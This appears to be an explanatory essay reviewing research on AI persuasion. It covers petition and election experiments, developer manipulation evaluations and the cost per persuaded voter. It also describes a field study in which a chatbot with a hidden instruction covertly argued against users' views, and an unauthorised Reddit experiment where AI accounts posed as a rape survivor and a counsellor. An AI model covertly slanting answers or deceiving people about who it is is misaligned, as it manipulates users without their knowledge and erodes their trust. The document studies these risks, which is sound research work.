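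The best strategy for getting signatures was to let the AI combine all the others, which added 23.7 points. Helping people plan when, where and how they would act added 21.2, and leading them through increasingly specific commitments added 20.6. All eight strategies worked, and the choice between them mattered less than having the conversation.

The findings on claim density may therefore not apply to political action. Facts can still encourage people to act if they are about the action itself. For example, the AI that raised more money than professional canvassers had instructions to explain what a donation achieves.

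Hackenburg and colleagues also found that attitudes changed mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did. The AI had apparently got many of the signers to act on a view they already held without changing their minds, an effect that ratings of that view would not measure.

Lin and colleagues found a similar pattern in their American election experiment. On a 100-point scale, supporters of each candidate said they were about two points more likely to vote after talking to their own side's chatbot than after talking to the other side's. The opposing chatbot's attempts to discourage them from voting had no detectable effect.

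People may also regret what a chatbot persuaded them to do. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), participants chose a book while shopping with a chatbot, then decided whether to keep it or take $1 instead. When the researchers revealed that the chatbot had been trying to persuade them, the share who wanted to keep the book fell by about 5 percentage points. With ordinary sponsored search results, the drop was 1.2 points, which could be chance.

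### What AI companies measure

In 2024, Anthropic had people rate a claim, such as that colleges should not pay athletes salaries, before and after reading a short argument by a human or one of its Claude models. Its best model at the time, Claude 3 Opus, was about as persuasive as the human writers. To check for demand effects and careless answers, Anthropic also showed people arguments against plain facts, such as the freezing point of water, and their ratings hardly moved. This shows that people won't pretend to believe something absurd, but they might still pretend to be persuaded on a debatable claim out of politeness.

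Anthropic's test measured changes of opinion, but only after a single message. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) calls the test's design unclear and notes that repeat participants were much more common among those who read human arguments.

OpenAI compared its models with people using ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to change it. Human raters scored replies from both. By early 2025, the models' replies scored higher than a randomly chosen human reply roughly 80% to 90% of the time. But the raters had not posted the opinions themselves, so the test measured how persuasive a reply seemed. Chen and colleagues criticise OpenAI for relying mainly on such impressions when it rated the persuasion risk of its o1 model as "medium".

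In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked by its Preparedness Framework, its plan for handling the most dangerous capabilities. The revised framework covered capabilities that could cause severe harm, such as thousands of deaths, if the harm was measurable and either sudden or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through rules for its models, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. The decision does not imply that its models were unpersuasive.

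Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025. A model reaches the threshold if people could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, in ways that could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports Google's human studies of Gemini 3 Pro. In nine experiments, 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India considered questions about public policy, finance or health. One group talked to a model that had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative techniques. A second group talked to a model that had the same kind of goal but no instruction to manipulate, and was told not to deceive. The control group read information cards. Participants rated their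 belief before and after, then chose whether to make commitments, including one involving money.

The cards were also one-sided, so these experiments measure what a conversation adds to biased text. Their effects cannot be compared directly with those from studies whose control groups discussed something unrelated.

Akbulut and colleagues found that the model could change beliefs and behaviour, but it was not consistently more successful when it used manipulative techniques more often. Developers therefore can't measure a model's influence just by counting manipulative phrases. Results also varied between countries and subjects, so a model that seems harmless when discussing British policy might still influence health decisions in India. For ethical reasons, the researchers could not risk causing serious harm, so judging whether a model has reached DeepMind's threshold means extrapolating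 from experiments with much lower stakes.

### Replacing the people with AI

Experiments with thousands of people are slow and expensive, and developers may want to test many versions of a model. *Ψ-Bench* (2026) describes two cheaper methods. Researchers have trained a model to score arguments, or had an LLM play the persuadee and report its opinion.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) used the second method. OpenAI's o4-mini played a voter while other models tried to persuade it to support or oppose a position, with the direction chosen at random. Nearly all the models succeeded more than half the time, which the report presents as evidence of a universal risk. But if success means only that the voter's final answer matches the assigned direction, the models would also succeed about half the time with a simulated voter that ignored every argument.

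LLMs can predict some experimental results well. In 2024, Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict the effects measured in 70 American survey experiments. Its predictions correlated at 0.85 with the real effects, though it tended to overestimate their size. It was less accurate on large studies that compared many ways of changing the same outcome, a task closer to a developer's choice between versions of a persuader. Most of these experiments used fixed materials, so they provide little evidence on whether an LLM can predict how a person will respond during a conversation.

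The reward model in the *Levers* experiments provides some evidence about conversations. Choosing replies by its scores made open models more persuasive, so the scores must have contained some information about what persuades people. But commercial models gained much less, and the method first required a large experiment with human participants.

Another weakness of simulated persuadees is that developers train LLMs to be cooperative. An LLM told to play a customer will usually keep replying when a bored or annoyed person could stop. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) compares simulated customers with real purchase outcomes and identifies this as a problem. Simulations can also be difficult to check. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) used LLMs both to play the users and to label their reactions, so errors that the models share could go unnoticed.

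Researchers can use simulations to test whether a model will attempt manipulation when told to, since that depends only on the model. They still need human participants to test whether the attempt works.

### The cost of a persuaded voter

A campaign would also want to know what each changed opinion costs. The framework by Chen and colleagues divides the cost of reaching someone by the probability of persuading them. They spent $199.74 on Facebook and Instagram advertisements inviting people to talk to a chatbot, and 55 people wrote at least one message. That is $3.63 per conversation, plus about $0.05 to run the AI. Their survey experiment suggested that a conversation raised support for lower college fees for immigrants by about 5 percentage points a month later, so the cost per persuaded voter is

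$3.68 ÷ 0.05 = $73.60, or about $74.

Offering people $1 to talk lowered the cost per persuaded voter to $53, and recruiting them through a survey company lowered it to $48. The term "persuaded voter" somewhat overstates the result, because the experiment measured support for a policy, not votes.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues estimated that showing someone a video advertisement costs about $0.05. They had not measured the lasting effect of a real campaign advertisement, so they used a three-minute video of a teacher supporting the policy, which was much longer than a typical advertisement and had also raised support by about 5 points after a month. But people in the experiment had to watch it and had been told to pay attention. Twelve experts estimated how much of an effect measured this way would remain in real life, for YouTube advertisements that viewers can't skip. Their median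 answer was 14%, but Chen and colleagues used the lowest, 1%. That reduces the effect to 0.05 points, so persuading one person costs $0.05 ÷ 0.0005 = $100. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports nearly the same figures from the version of the study published in 2026, with $48 to $75 for chatbots and $100 for traditional methods.

They did not reduce the chatbot's effect at all. The table shows how much this matters.

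| Share of the survey effect that remains in real life | Advertisement | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1 | $74 |
| 14% | $7 | $526 |
| 1% | $100 | $7,360 |

The published comparison takes the advertisement's cost from the bottom row and the chatbot's from the top. That suits a worst-case estimate of the danger from chatbots, but a campaign deciding what to buy would want a fairer comparison. People who choose to talk to a chatbot probably pay more attention than people waiting for a video to start, so the chatbot's effect may need a smaller reduction. Even so, if advertisements keep 14% of their effect, a $3.68 conversation would have to persuade about half of the people who had it to be as good value as the advertisements.

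More persuasive models would help, but not enough. If chatbots became 1.5 times as persuasive, roughly their advantage over an advertisement in the later experiment on the same policy, the $74 would fall only to about $49. Cheaper models would make almost no difference, because only five cents of the $3.68 went to running the AI and the rest went to finding someone willing to talk to it.

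## What happens in ordinary use

A campaign has to find people willing to talk to its chatbot, but an AI company already has millions of users. It could secretly instruct its chatbot to favour a policy in conversations those users were having anyway. When researchers tried this for eight weeks, it moved opinions about a tenth as far as one openly persuasive conversation did. Campaigns used AI to text voters in 2026, but few voters replied, and news reports don't include any measurement of the effect on votes.

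### A chatbot with a hidden instruction

Velez and colleagues built a chatbot platform for their field experiment, with web search, file uploads and voice conversations, much like commercial ones. They emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. New users could bring a summary of their preferences from the chatbot they already used. They then spent four weeks getting used to the platform and received small payments for tasks such as planning trips and checking political claims.

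In August 2026 the researchers randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups:

- The stealth group (1,422 people) used a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against their view of universal basic income.
- The control group (1,106 people) used the same chatbot without the instruction.
- The overt group (632 people) also used the ordinary chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income during the final survey.

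The chatbot was instructed to watch for conversations about topics like jobs, taxes or automation, and to add a sentence or two for or against basic income "at most once per conversation, briefly". If no opening arose, it was not to mention basic income. Another AI model checked each mention, and the platform deleted closing paragraphs that seemed forced.

Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and it relates to many everyday topics. They also paid participants $4 for each week with at least ten conversations. Even so, after five weeks the chatbot had mentioned basic income to only a third of the stealth group. The researchers then added an economics story to every user's daily news summary and suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, the share had risen to 60%.

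### Eight weeks against one conversation

The table compares the two kinds of persuasion. The vote is hypothetical and counts neutral answers as "no".

| | Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on attitudes | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| Effect on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Effect on a yes-or-no vote | 1 pp | 21 pp |
| 95% interval for the vote | −1.6 to 3.7 pp | 16.9 to 24.9 pp |
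| Median words in sentences naming basic income, per conversation | 54 | 212 |

The stealth effect is hard to distinguish from zero. It passed the preregistered one-sided test, but its 95% interval runs from almost exactly zero to 0.069 SD. Seven weekly surveys, each with one question about basic income, showed no detectable effect.

One reason is that people rarely saw the argument. Four in ten people in the stealth group never saw basic income mentioned, and the chatbot raised it in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the estimated effect on people who saw an argument for the assigned side was only 0.068 SD, about a fifth of the overt effect.

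The mentions were also short. People who saw the argument saw it in nearly three conversations on average, so they read perhaps 150 words about basic income over eight weeks. That isn't far below the 212 words in the overt conversation, which suggests that the setting mattered as well as the length. Someone who wants help with a household budget has little reason to think about a passing remark on basic income, or to raise an objection that the chatbot could answer.

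Secrecy does not seem to have been the obstacle. In the earlier test on the same platform, when the researchers paid people to discuss social media, a covertly one-sided chatbot moved their opinions by 0.17 SD. The effect had shrunk to 0.03 SD by the final survey, about nine weeks after the test ended.

The comparison with the overt conversation also exaggerates the gap, because the researchers measured that conversation's effect immediately, whereas some people in the stealth group had last seen the argument weeks before the final survey. If the overt effect faded as in the *Levers* experiments, about 0.14 SD would remain after a month, only twice the estimated stealth effect on those reached. Velez and colleagues planned a follow-up four weeks later that would have tested this, but cancelled it because the stealth effect was so small.

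More exposure did not seem to persuade users more. The researchers used earlier conversations to predict which users would give the chatbot the most openings to persuade them. The top third had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average and the bottom third had 0.78, yet the top third moved no further. But this is weak evidence that repetition doesn't work. If every persuasive conversation had the same small effect, the top third should have moved only about 0.03 SD further, which the experiment was too small to detect.

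### What users noticed

Compared with the control group, people in the stealth group were more likely to say that the platform felt biased (by 0.12 SD) and was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 SD). They were also 0.11 SD less willing to keep using it or recommend it to a friend. Both these differences and the persuasive effect were small.

The stealth group trusted the platform about as much as the other groups did and sent about as many messages. But participants were paid for their conversations, so the message counts are weak evidence about whether a company would lose customers.

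People noticed the overt persuasion far more, rating it 1.55 SD higher than a neutral conversation on trying to persuade them and 1.28 SD higher on bias. It still changed their minds, so noticing persuasion is not enough to stop it. Velez and colleagues argue that a company would have to raise politics more often or argue harder to have much effect, and that either would be easier to detect. They point to May 2025, when xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about subjects such as baseball.

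### How far the result applies

Stealth persuasion was probably easier in the experiment than it would normally be, because the payments and suggested topics created extra opportunities for it. Velez and colleagues also expect smaller effects on more polarised issues or in a prominent election. A company could try to push users generally to the left or right, but that would change answers on many subjects and give outsiders more chances to spot the bias.

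Other features of the study may have made persuasion harder. The instruction was deliberately restrained, and the researchers did not train the models to be more persuasive or feed them biased sources. Participants had used the chatbot for only four weeks before the persuasion began. They also knew that they were in a study and might encounter persuasive information, which could have made them more wary.

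The experiment therefore provides good evidence about one quiet change to a chatbot's instructions, but much less about a chatbot that people have confided in for years or about conversations where users bring up politics themselves.

### How often people discuss politics with chatbots

People seldom raise elections with a chatbot until they are about to vote. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 American conversations with its chatbot Claude from one week in late September. About 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, 0.51% were about elections or voting, and 0.01% asked whom or what to vote for.

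By Election Day, about 10% of conversations touched on politics and more than 5% were about elections or voting, the latter about ten times the share in September, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). Most people wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood. But they were much more likely to ask for help deciding in obscure contests, such as judicial races or ballot measures.

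That exception matters because, as the overt experiments suggested, people seem easiest to persuade on topics they have heard little about. Velez and colleagues expect people who raise politics with a chatbot to be politically engaged and hard to persuade. That seems likely for someone asking about the president, but an engaged voter may still know nothing about the candidates for county judge.

Estimates of political use depend heavily on the definition. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, from the newsletter Free Systems, used other data from Anthropic and a narrower definition, which covered conversations mainly about politics and public records. It put politics at about half a percent of American conversations in April and May 2026, close to the share for home furnishing. In states with a primary election in May, the political share rose by about 20% relative to states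 that voted later. Only 3% of political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation.

A topic can also make up a small share of conversations even when a large share of people ask about it. If everyone had 200 conversations with a chatbot in a month, and exactly one was about the election, elections would make up only 0.5% of conversations. Higher Ground Labs' *A debrief from Higher Ground’s California Primary AI Debrief, June 24, 2026* (2026) reports a poll in which 15% of voters planned to use a chatbot to learn about candidates. The poll measured plans rather than actual use, but its result is compatible with the tiny share of conversations about elections.

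None of these figures shows that the chatbots changed anyone's mind. They show how many opportunities a biased chatbot would have had.

### Campaigns that text voters

Some campaigns have used AI to start conversations by text message instead of waiting for voters to raise the subject. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group supporting the liberal candidate Chris Taylor texted more than 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided. The texts introduced a virtual assistant that could answer questions about Taylor. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) reports that just over 10,000 people, about 1%, replied. Taylor won easily, but we can't tell from the result whether the texts helped.

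If those 10,000 conversations had all worked as well as the overt conversation about basic income, which moved votes by 21 percentage points, the campaign would have gained about 2,100 votes, or 0.2% of the people it texted. The true figure is probably much lower, because people chose whether to reply and could stop after one message.

NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* quotes a partner at Vector Political, another company that runs such conversations. He said that 5% to 10% of people respond and that 10% to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts. He also said the company had sent 2.5 million texts and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one conversation per hundred texts. That is lower than the response rate he gave, but the two statements could both be true if the company texted each person several times. The figures come from someone selling the service,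 and they measure engagement, not persuasion.

CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes a West Virginia Democrat who used chatbots to text voters even though he called himself "personally pretty against AI". According to Tadepalli, one campaign told CBS that 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied, and that 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more.

A campaign could measure whether its chatbot works by waiting until voters reply to its texts, then randomly connecting them to either a persuasive chatbot or one that only explains how to vote. To detect an effect of five percentage points among those who reply, it would need about 1,600 survey answers from each group. The Wisconsin campaign had enough replies to attempt this. If a campaign instead texted a random half of voters and the true effect across all of them was 0.2 points, it would need about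 a million survey answers from each half to detect the effect reliably.

### The case that AI persuasion is missing

Tadepalli argues that if AI were as persuasive in the world as in experiments, people would have seen the results by now. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements for the 2026 midterms. Republicans paid for about 90% of them, so if AI had caused a late swing, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, Democrats did better than predicted in key races, by roughly four points.

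Foreign propaganda has not done well either. In OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations that used its models, none of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they had spread. Many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

Tadepalli thinks experiments make persuasion unusually easy. Participants volunteer their attention, probably don't hold their views very strongly, and treat the AI as a trustworthy source. Outside the laboratory, a persuader must first get people to listen. Simon similarly calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and attention the hard one, and therefore doubts that AI persuasion will make as much difference as some people claim, for good or ill.

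The point about attention fits both the stealth experiment and the text campaigns. The election results are much weaker evidence, because campaigns used AI to make advertisements, whereas the large effects in experiments came from conversations. Polls can also be wrong by several points for other reasons, such as which voters agree to answer them. Republicans might have done slightly worse without the advertisements, and nobody could tell from the result. The midterms make it unlikely that AI advertising moved votes by many points, but they can't rule out an effect of half a point.

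### Small effects and close elections

An effect too small to show up in polls can still change who wins, as Velez and colleagues point out about their own result. Suppose five million people vote in a state, and 30% of them use a chatbot that secretly favours one candidate. Chatbots and advertisements have moved votes on policies at least six times as much as votes for presidential candidates, so assume the chatbot has a sixth of the one-point effect on basic income. About 2,500 people would then switch sides, changing the gap between two candidates by 5,000 votes. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000.

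But that calculation relies on a one-point effect that could easily be zero. A company also can't know in advance which election will be that close, so it would have to run the operation widely. It would also lose everything it gained if a rival company favoured the other side.

Another reply to Tadepalli and Simon is that people are using chatbots more, but more use alone would not change the stealth result much, since reaching everyone would only about double the average effect. It would matter more if people started having long political conversations by choice, because these would resemble the overt conversation. Election questions increased on Election Day, which is a sign that this could happen, although most of those users were looking up information.

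### Influence that nobody notices

Successful influence may go unnoticed, and this is the hardest reply to test. Tadepalli asks whether readers have ever seen an anonymous account change anyone's mind with an AI-written comment, but people who could recognise such a comment would be less likely to be persuaded by it. Similarly, OpenAI can report only the influence operations it catches.

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran an unauthorised experiment in which they used AI accounts to post more than 1,700 comments on the Reddit forum ChangeMyView. Some accounts pretended to be people with relevant experience, including a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. For some comments, an AI first guessed the other user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their past posts. The forum's users had not agreed to take part, and its rules banned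 undisclosed AI comments.

Users of the forum award a "delta" to anyone who changes their view. In a draft summary of the results, the researchers reported that the AI comments earned deltas three to six times as often as human comments. Comments tailored to the person did hardly any better than generic ones. The researchers also reported that users never raised concerns that the comments might be AI-generated. The forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025, and after an outcry the researchers decided not to publish the results.

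The comparison with humans is weak because the researchers did not randomly assign people to human or AI replies. The human average may include many brief or careless comments, and people can give a delta without committing to anything. Still, the deltas came from unpaid people discussing subjects they had chosen, so persuasion by AI happens outside surveys. The experiment doesn't refute the argument about attention, since people go to ChangeMyView to read arguments against their views.

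Secret persuasion by an AI company would leave more evidence than a fake Reddit account, because the chatbot has to put the argument in its answers. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could regularly ask chatbots the same questions and look for changes. That should catch a chatbot that gives everyone the same slanted answer. But the chatbot in their experiment argued for basic income with some users and against it with others, and usually didn't mention it. Auditors would need many accounts with different political views and long histories of ordinary conversation to catch that.
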